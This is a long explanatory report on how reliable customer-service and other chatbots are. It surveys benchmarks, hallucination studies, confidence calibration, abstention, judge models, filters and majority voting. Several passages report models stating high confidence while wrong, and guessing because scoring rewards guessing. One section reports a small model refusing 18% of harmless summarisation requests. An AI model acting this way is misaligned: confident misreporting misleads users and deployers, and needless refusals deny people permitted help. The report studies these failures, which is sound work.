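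The paper lists several limits. It used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and different software around the model might change the results. Its safety scores rely on a language model's judgment, and the paper acknowledges that its choice of measures is subjective. The tests also turned off, where possible, the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, so companies that leave it on may see less consistent behavior than these results suggest.

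### When the test is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton HAL's results page for the corrected set, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight against policy or to book travel on a date in the past.

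An agent that followed the policy correctly could therefore fail. When the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, accuracy rose substantially. Calibration improved too, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Older τ-bench airline scores are poor evidence of how often chatbots fail. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from an audit by Amazon.

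Mistakes in setting up a test can also inflate scores. In December 2025, Princeton HAL withdrew one agent's *TAU-bench Airline* results because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

The banking test seems to have fewer flaws. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one, and annotators read 194 of the conversations. They found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have stopped a correct agent from succeeding. Mistakes this rare can't explain a failure rate of about half.

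### Rewording and faults

Real customers won't phrase requests the way a test's author does, and a company's systems will sometimes be down. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) simulates both problems in 20 simple tasks covering scheduling, travel, support and online shopping. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording. When Gupta paraphrased the requests and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, the rate fell to 88.1%.

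Gupta also made the tools fail at random. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that stopped to reflect on its mistakes recovered from only 35 of 52. Rate limits, where a system refuses further requests for a while, caused the most failures because agents tended to give up instead of waiting. But each type of fault had only 80 attempts, and the gap between rate limits (93.75% success) and timeouts (98.75%) is four conversations.

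Both models in the study are old, and each task ran only twice in each condition. Gupta advises companies to expect 70–80% in production when the benchmark score is 90%, but the study contains no production data, so this is a guess. The finding that models are sensitive to wording is more convincing, since Rabanser and colleagues also found this with newer models.

Agents can respond differently to the same request. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six older models 19 office tasks ten times each. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, but the details they filled in, such as search terms and dates, varied from run to run. When the choice of tools was stable, 90% of attempts were correct, compared with 61% when it was not. A company can detect unstable tool choice without knowing the right answers, which makes it an easy warning sign to use.

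Yagubyan found no significant link between failure and variation in the details an agent fills in, and calls such variation benign. That may be true of a search term, but a refund amount is also such a detail, and wrong amounts were the most common violation in the airline tests.

### Errors that carry over between turns

The τ-bench tests mainly measure whether an agent does the right thing, while other benchmarks, such as HalluHard and Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, measure whether a model's statements are true. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses three-turn conversations in which a second model asks the follow-up questions. The 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looks up and reads the sources.

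As of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. Fan and colleagues chose obscure topics on purpose, so an ordinary customer's questions should produce far fewer errors. The judge agreed with human readers on only 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

In law, research and medicine, models hallucinated more as the conversation went on. Each reply builds on everything before it, including the model's own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared in later ones. In programming, models hallucinated less as the conversation went on, probably because those conversations started with a broad request and narrowed to a specific fix.

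Errors that carry over from one reply to the next matter most in products with long conversations, such as tutoring. A pupil who sees the same wrong claim three times may take the repetition as confirmation. Testers will also misjudge the risk of a long conversation if they check each reply as if its chance of error did not depend on earlier replies.

Web search helped much more with finding real sources than with reporting them accurately. For questions about research, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the sources the model cited still did not support 29.5% of its claims. A link to a real document makes such mistakes harder to spot, because a reader who only checks that the document exists will miss them.

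In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the works were invented than when they were real but obscure. A model's training data may include just enough about an obscure painter for the model to guess.

A good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 98.8% on the telecom test, but a related model, GLM-4.7 in its reasoning mode, had a hallucination rate of 77.1% on HalluHard without web search.

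### Spoken service

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of the retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing when it could reason before answering. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31% and 51% over a clear line with an American accent, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, other accents, interruptions and a patchy connection.

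The averages hide large differences between callers. Accents alone reduced the clear-line score of xAI's agent by 38% but hardly affected that of Google's. A company could choose a system that works well in its own tests, then find that it repeatedly fails a particular group of customers.

Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79–90% of the failures to the agent rather than to the simulated caller. Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address. This is frustrating, but the caller knows the call has failed. Agents also completed one part of a request and left the rest undone, which a caller may discover only weeks later.

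These models date from the winter of 2025–26, and voice systems are improving quickly. Barres, who worked on the benchmark, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason before answering. But those text models scored only about 54%, so voice agents that matched them would still be far behind the best text agents.

### What simulated customers cannot show

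Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers are simpler than real ones. The simulated customers don't vary much in expertise, and they rarely use slang, local expressions or broken grammar. A real customer may not know what they want or may leave out an essential fact, so simulations probably make some requests look easier than they are.

The choice of tasks can also make a chatbot look less reliable than it would be in practice. Sierra designed its banking tasks to be difficult, and nobody has weighted them by how often customers make such requests. If most of a bank's customers only want to know their balance or replace a card, its chatbot could do much better than 51%. A company needs a sample of its own conversations to estimate its failure rate, and the sample must be large if failures are rare.

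An agent can update the database correctly and still tell the customer something false. It might cancel the right flight and refund the right amount, but give the wrong date for the money's arrival. The tests check only some of what the agent tells the customer, so they can miss such an error. A real customer who relied on that date could miss a rent payment. Tests with simulated customers can measure how often agents make mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes real customers would notice or how much harm the unnoticed ones would do.

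Most of these tests also need a definite right answer. A program can check whether a refund was recorded, but there is no similar record to check when a pupil comes away with a misunderstanding or a companion chatbot's reply makes a lonely person feel worse.

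## Can a model tell that its own answer is wrong?

If a model could tell when it was probably wrong, it could decline, ask a question or hand the conversation over, and the deployer might not have to pay for a second model to check its replies. Measurements of this ability are mixed, although critics often say that language models lack it entirely. On short factual questions, some models released in 2026 usually decline instead of giving a wrong answer. On tasks with several steps, a model's stated confidence is often no better than chance at separating good replies from bad ones.

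### Why models guess

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then train it further to be helpful and accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages lead models to guess.

In the first stage, the problem is facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities in the text, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting errors by comparing two tasks, writing valid replies and sorting ready-made replies into valid ones and errors. Any model that can write replies can also sort them, by accepting each one to which it gives a high enough probability. If half the replies to be sorted are valid and half are random errors, the model's error rate when writing will be at least about twice its error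 rate when sorting. A model that sorts 10% of replies wrongly will therefore write errors at least about 20% of the time.

The exact bound is lower because it subtracts two terms. The first is the number of valid replies divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for a birthday because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The second measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and the first stage of training tends to keep this difference small.

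Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. A small airline's fee for changing the name on a ticket probably appears much less often, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

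The bound does not make hallucinations inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain.

Later training should teach models to say "I don't know", but developers compare models on benchmarks that mostly discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that answer. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one always declines to answer, while the other guesses and gets six right and 24 wrong. If only correct answers earn credit, the model that guesses scores 76 and the other scores 70.

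| Penalty for each wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 |
| 1 point | 70 | 52 |
| 3 points | 70 | 4 |
| 9 points | 70 | −140 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the less trustworthy model scores higher. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes a guess worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of three points, 90% requires nine, and the 97.5% that the illustrative company needs requires 39.

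In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question so that the model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but at three or nine points per error, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

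The experiments changed the questions and the scoring but did not retrain any models, so none of these papers directly tested the claim that benchmarks cause models to guess. That claim rests on the incentives benchmarks create.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be poor in calibration or discrimination, which *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on calibrating language models, measures separately. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Discrimination is how well the scores give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

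A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every reply is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A poorly calibrated model can still do better than chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62% and it settled only nine (10%), but its AUROC was 0.71. It settled three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80–89%, and two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%.

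A deployer can correct poor calibration by comparing past confidence scores with past results and adjusting new scores to match. This adjustment can't fix poor discrimination, because the scores lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination therefore matters more for catching errors, and Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have improved less consistently in discrimination than in calibration.

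### Word probabilities

When a model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A detector can average the probabilities of the chosen words, or measure how much more probable each was than the next most likely candidate. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers depend on wording as well as content. A model may split its probability between "seven days", "7 days" and "a week", so that each gets a low probability even when the refund period is right. It can also give a high probability to a misconception that is common in its training text. Later training distorts the probabilities further. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts in which GPT-4's probabilities closely match its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning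 and less closely after it. Providers of frontier models often do not disclose the probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026).

Small open models are easier to test because anyone can download and inspect them. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested two, each with about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Word probabilities separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.89 for Qwen. These figures are imprecise because each model answered at most a dozen of its 200 questions correctly. The ranking of the four detectors tested also nearly reversed between the two models, so deployers should test a detector on the model they will use.

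### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 frontier models for an answer and a confidence rating on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation. Others were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, level with the only human tester at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser.

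This mix of questions probably helps the models, because it is fairly easy to recognize that a question about a kiosk is unanswerable. Telling good answers from bad ones is harder when the questions are similar. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents answer questions by combining facts from several documents, then asked them to rate their confidence. The AUROC of these ratings was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model.

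In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) found that a small model did no better. They audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, and that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47, where 0.5 is chance). They also trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability. Its AUROC was only 0.55, so those features were almost no help.

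*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models notice a mistake as they make it. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved math problems and stated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, then located the first mistake in each faulty solution. At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. The AUROC for telling sound steps from faulty ones was between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

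Theron then changed the confidence tag at the faulty step to 10% and let the model continue. Compared with a 95% tag, this raised the share of solutions that recovered by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The models could often correct a mistake when it had a low confidence tag, but they hardly ever assigned one themselves. Tagging every step with low confidence would not solve this, because low tags on correct steps made the models abandon sound reasoning and cut their success rate by up to 23 points.

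### Agreement between repeated samples

A detector can also run the same request several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, while details it invents tend to change between answers.

Semantic entropy measures how much a chatbot's answers differ in meaning rather than wording. A small language model first groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "seven days" and "a week". If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For five answers, it is 0 if all mean seven days, about 1.4 if three mean seven days, one says ten days and one says a month, and 2.3 if all five differ in meaning. The detector flags any reply whose semantic entropy is above a chosen threshold.

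Mehta extended the idea to the actions an agent takes. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, and Mehta counted the different search sequences they used and measured how much their answers varied. The best of these measures predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding stated confidence to the measure did not improve it.

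A chatbot could run each question three times and answer only when the runs agree. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 80% to 88% but reduced the share of questions it answered to 55%. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised accuracy by only about one point and reduced the share answered to 65%.

Comparing a model's runs misses errors that it repeats every time. These made up 61% of Claude's mistakes but only 25% of Llama's, so agreement between runs may become less useful as models become more consistent. Mehta also found that question difficulty explained much of the link between disagreement and failure, and all of it for Claude. Agreement may therefore help less in a product whose requests are all about equally hard.

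Kalai and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation on their factual questions. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The following results are inferred from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Share of wrong answers removed | Share of right answers lost |
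|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% | 8% |

For the first two models, this is close to the detector in the earlier calculation, which caught 60% of bad replies and flagged 10% of good ones. Every model's accuracy also fell, which may make developers hesitate to use such checks.

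On small models too, agreement between repeated answers was a better sign of correctness than the model's stated confidence. For Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79 for agreement across five samples. Having the model decline to answer when its samples disagreed cut confident inventions from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 43% to 83%.

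Repeated runs are hard to use in customer service because an agent cannot cancel the same flight three times to see whether it does so consistently. The company could give each run its own copy of the booking system, or compare the agent's plans before any of them takes effect.

### Probes that read internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these for thousands of answers already marked right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Probing requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a frontier model does not have. The results below come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

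Internal signals look good when researchers test them in isolation. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) tested a method related to the probe. The method measures how each layer would have to change to make the reply begin with a word such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately". Across eleven models, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86. It was far better at predicting whether the model would answer at all, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Unlike a refusal, which depends only on the model, a correct answer also depends on facts about the world.

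Much of what probes find in a model's activations may also be available without them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined all the signals they could get from the question, the answer, the word probabilities and repeated samples. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity codes and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement, because the code alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one model.

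*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar limit in a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. A probe was much better calibrated, but it was no better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758).

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting the model's judgement of its own answer, since models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested this by asking four models whether their own answers to math and film questions were correct. Lu then examined cases where a model had rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. The probes often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. Such a probe would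 be worst at catching the errors a model endorses, which are the ones most likely to reach a user. Lu deliberately selected these conflicts, so the study does not show how common they are in practice.

The next table gives AUROC figures for frontier and small models separately.

| Signal | Frontier models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | often unavailable to deployers | 0.72–0.89 |
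| Stated confidence | 0.52–0.55 on document questions, 0.71 on open conjectures | 0.47–0.56 in most tests, 0.76 for the forecasting model |
| Agreement between runs | 0.62–0.78 | 0.69–0.89 |
| Internal signals | unavailable to deployers | 0.76–0.86 |

The figures come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But a deployer of a frontier model can usually get only stated confidence and agreement, which scored lowest in the tests of agents.

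### What an AUROC of 0.75 means for customers

An AUROC does not directly show how many errors a detector will catch or how many good replies it will hold back. A standard way to estimate both is to assume that the detector's scores for good and bad replies follow two bell curves of equal width. The deployer then chooses a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more errors but holds back more good replies.

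| AUROC | Good replies flagged when catching 80% of errors | Errors caught when flagging 5% of good replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 75% | 7% |
| 0.62 | 66% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 46% | 24% |
| 0.86 | 25% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 75% |

The conversion gives a fair idea of the trade-off, although real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly. Stated confidence fits especially poorly because it bunches near 100%. In Mehta's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best setting caught 64% of failures, but about three in four of its flags were false alarms.

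Suppose the company with 100,000 conversations and 95% accuracy uses a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 and wants to catch 80% of bad replies. The detector flags 4,000 of the 5,000 bad replies, but also about 43,000 good ones. Staff receive these 47,000 conversations, and only one in twelve contains an error. If staff give wrong answers as often as the IRS phone staff did on tax law, they will make about 6,500 mistakes, compared with the 5,000 the chatbot would have made in all 100,000 conversations without a detector.

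Statistical methods can use a chatbot's confidence score to guarantee a limit on errors, but they cannot make the score better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If the score distinguishes them poorly, the chatbot meets the limit mainly by declining many requests it would have handled correctly.

### Models that decline when they don't know

The strongest evidence that models can recognize their own limits comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a factual recall test of 6,000 short, difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without documents or web search, and are told that declining is better than answering wrongly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

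When the test came out in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% wrongly.

Results had changed a lot by December 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. It scored this well even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%.

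The 4% and the 12% measure different things. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. Of Fable 5.2's replies, 21% were not correct, including roughly 12% that were wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models and, for simplicity, ignores partly correct answers.

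| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% | 67 |
| Invented cautious model | 60% | 4% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 58 |
| Invented tiny model | 5% | 8% | 7.6% | 60% | −3 |

The tiny model has a low hallucination rate because it declines to answer nearly every question, yet most of the answers it gives are wrong. This is an extreme case, but LFM3-1.7B, a real model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 8%.

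Gemini 4 Carbon's result is still impressive. Whatever its accuracy, it answered no more than about 4% of all questions wrongly. Its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the list, so its accuracy is probably no more than about two-thirds. If so, it declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions. The test does not measure how many of those it would have got right if it had tried. If we treat the model as a detector of its own errors, the hallucination rate measures the errors it misses but not its false alarms.

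Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. If the penalty for an error were nine points instead of one, the hypothetical cautious model would score 46 and Fable 5.2 would score −29. Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty, but its published score does not show how much more often.

### Why this may not carry over to policies and people

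To decline a question in a recall test, a model has to recognize that it lacks a fact. A chatbot applying a company's policy may have every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly. The banking agents that filed a customer's dispute before asking for a higher credit limit had all the information they needed about the customer but overlooked a rule about the order of the two steps. Nothing about the task would have prompted them to decline.

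The evidence on confidence fits this explanation. Mehta's agents had access to the necessary documents, and Theron's models were given the whole math problem, yet their stated confidence was close to useless for telling whether their answers were right. Mehta's frontier models are about a year older than the leaders on AA-Omniscience, so newer models may do better on such tasks, but a high score for recalling facts is not evidence that they do.

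How often a single model declines to answer also varies a lot between tasks. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model 110 questions with a false premise, such as the properties of something that does not exist, and it confidently answered 69% of them. The same model refused to summarize 18% of a set of harmless texts. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, showing that training models to reason can make them less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

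Instructions matter as well. AA-Omniscience explicitly encourages models to decline, while a company may instruct its chatbot to resolve as many requests as possible.

Assessing a distressed user is even less like recalling a fact, because the conversation may not contain what the model needs to know. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. In their harmless example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. A companion chatbot faces the same problem when someone writes "I'm fine" but isn't, because no one could tell from the message alone whether a cheerful reply is a mistake.

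Models can also be confidently wrong about who is writing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify a teenager's writing and rated their confidence. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. The models tended to treat a writing style as evidence of age, and those that most often made this mistake reported 73–88% confidence. For three of the six models, an app that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would tend to send correct answers and miss the errors.

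## Can a second system or the user catch the error?

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its reply is right, so a deployer may want an outside check. The deployer can compare the reply with source documents, have a second model judge it, run it through a filter, or combine the votes of several models. Errors that these checks miss reach the user, who may not notice them.

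### Comparing a reply with its source

A grounding check compares a chatbot's reply with the policy page, so it can detect when the reply allows ten days for a refund but the page allows seven, even without knowledge of airlines.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested such checks on 2,675 replies from six language models. Annotators had already marked every passage that conflicted with the source or lacked support in it. The researchers compared GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary generative model, with five "decision models", which only choose between fixed verdicts and give each a probability. GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models were almost equally accurate on average, but they made very different mistakes. The last three columns of the table show the results of applying their error rates to the illustrative company, with 100,000 conversations,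 95% accuracy, a $5 saving per conversation and a $200 loss per failure.

| Checker | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged | Undetected failures | Handoffs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 1,575 | 6,465 | $153,000 |
| Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 1,030 | 17,650 | $206,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 295 | 32,065 | $281,000 |

GPT-6 Sol earns the company the most if a failure costs more than about $100. Perplexity Decider does better when failures cost less, because it holds back so few good replies. The ranking also depends on how often the staff give wrong answers. If they do so as often as the IRS phone staff did on tax law, customers would receive about 4,700 wrong answers in total with GPT-6 Sol and 2,500 with Perplexity Decider.

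A reply with one error is harder to catch than a reply with several. Perplexity Decider flagged 96% of replies with at least three unsupported passages, but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol still flagged 91% of the replies with one. Checkers that work claim by claim can also raise many false alarms. The one in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 86% of unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged were supported.

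A grounding check compares a reply with its source document, so it won't catch a reply that accurately repeats last year's refund policy. Catching that error requires checking the document's date or version, just as confirming that a refund went through requires checking the booking system.

Sometimes a check doesn't do what its name suggests. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a live service that extracts values from technical datasheets. The service's grounding check raised a flag only when the search for a quoted value crashed, not when the search ran normally and the value was missing from the source.

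### A second model as judge

Often there is no document to check a reply against, so a judge model has to rely on what it learned in training and on whether the reply makes sense. Cost and delay are no longer much of an obstacle. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the decision model Jev takes about 0.15 seconds per verdict and costs 4.4 cents per thousand verdicts, and that its accuracy across several kinds of judgment was 1.7 points below GPT-6's.

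How well a judge works depends heavily on the kind of error. These are more of the results from Liu and colleagues:

| Error | GPT-6 Sol: flagged / false alarms | Perplexity Decider: flagged / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, planted by researchers | 92% / 7% | 92% / 3% |
| Invented or unverifiable fact in a real chatbot reply | 59% / 22% | 44% / 16% |
| Wrong fact, planted by researchers | 72% / 12% | 59% / 6% |
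| Wrong fact in a real chatbot reply | 83% / 48% | 72% / 42% |
| Document that contradicts itself | 69% / 13% | 55% / 5% |
| Reply that breaks an instruction | 86% / 28% | 59% / 17% |

Both judges did much better on planted errors than on errors chatbots had made on their own. The datasets differ in other ways, including how annotators marked the errors, so planting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a vendor that tests its detector on planted errors will probably overestimate how well it catches the errors chatbots make on their own.

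In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in answers about American companies' financial filings. They raised or lowered amounts by 15–40% and shifted percentages by 3–12 points. Five models looked for suspicious figures without seeing the filings. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the errors, GPT-4o 72.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. These rates alone don't show how useful the models would be as checkers, because a model could catch 87% of the errors while also flagging many correct numbers.

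The models caught 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar argue that more skepticism can't fix this. If a report gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, both figures are plausible for a company of that size, and only the filing shows which is right. The argument seems sound for facts the judge has never seen. A judge might have memorized the true figure for a company as famous as Boeing, but if a chatbot quotes $75 instead of $60 for a name change on a small airline, a judge can't detect the error without the price list.

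The same experiment shows that checks catch more errors when they run early. GPT-4o caught 72.0% of the wrong numbers at the start, but only 50.9% after three more models had calculated with them, written them up and edited the text. Even a simple program that compared the numbers with reference values fell from 91.9% to 67.1%, because an error that began as a plain figure had become part of a growth rate or a sentence about "cost headwinds". Checks after every step left 16.2% of the errors in the final report, compared with 58.4% for a single check at the end. That comparison favors checking every step, because the final check could only report errors and not correct them, whereas a chatbot's final check can hold the reply back. But an airline would still do better to check the refund amount when the model calculates it than after the model has written the reply.

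A judge's confidence can help decide which verdicts need a second opinion. Liu and colleagues passed the best decision model's least certain verdicts to the second-best model, and this beat GPT-6 Sol on three of the five kinds of error at 1–3% of its cost. They used the same test data to choose what share of verdicts to pass on, which slightly inflates the result. The method depends on the first judge being unsure when it is wrong. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first judge because it was at least 90% confident in 69% of its mistakes.

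### Filters and rules

A content filter sorts text into forbidden and permitted categories. It may check for particular words or use a small model trained on examples of forbidden content, such as slurs, sexual content or instructions for self-harm. It helps catch replies that would be unacceptable to send to anyone. It can't catch a wrong refund period, such as "ten days", because the words themselves aren't forbidden.

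Filters also struggle with replies that are harmful only in context. Tips for eating less may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A filter that reads one reply at a time misses an earlier message in which the user mentioned the disorder. In a game, a filter is likely to make the opposite error and flag harmless replies, since a villain's threats may look like real ones.

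When forbidden content is rare, most of a filter's flags are false alarms. Suppose one reply in 100,000 contains a slur, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other replies. It would block about 100 harmless replies for every slur. That may be acceptable for slurs, but a deployer who judged the filter by the share of its flags that were correct would think it was broken.

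Rules in ordinary code, such as the limit on refunds, are more dependable than filters but catch only the errors their author anticipated.

### Does a vote among several models help?

Suppose five models each answer wrongly 5% of the time and the majority decides. A wrong majority needs at least three errors. If errors are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

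This would cut errors by a factor of about 40. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) base a product design on this calculation in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the software company Lyzr. They say that up to 13 votes would reduce errors to 3.4 per million. They state their assumption that errors are independent, and justify it by the different random seeds and settings of each run. But a new seed doesn't remove an error that a model makes every time, or a misconception that all five models learned from the same websites.

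Even a few shared errors make the majority vote much less reliable. Suppose each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but 1% of questions mislead all five and the remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 1.06% of cases, nine times the rate the formula gives. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 1%.

Measurements show that real models share far more than that:

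- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
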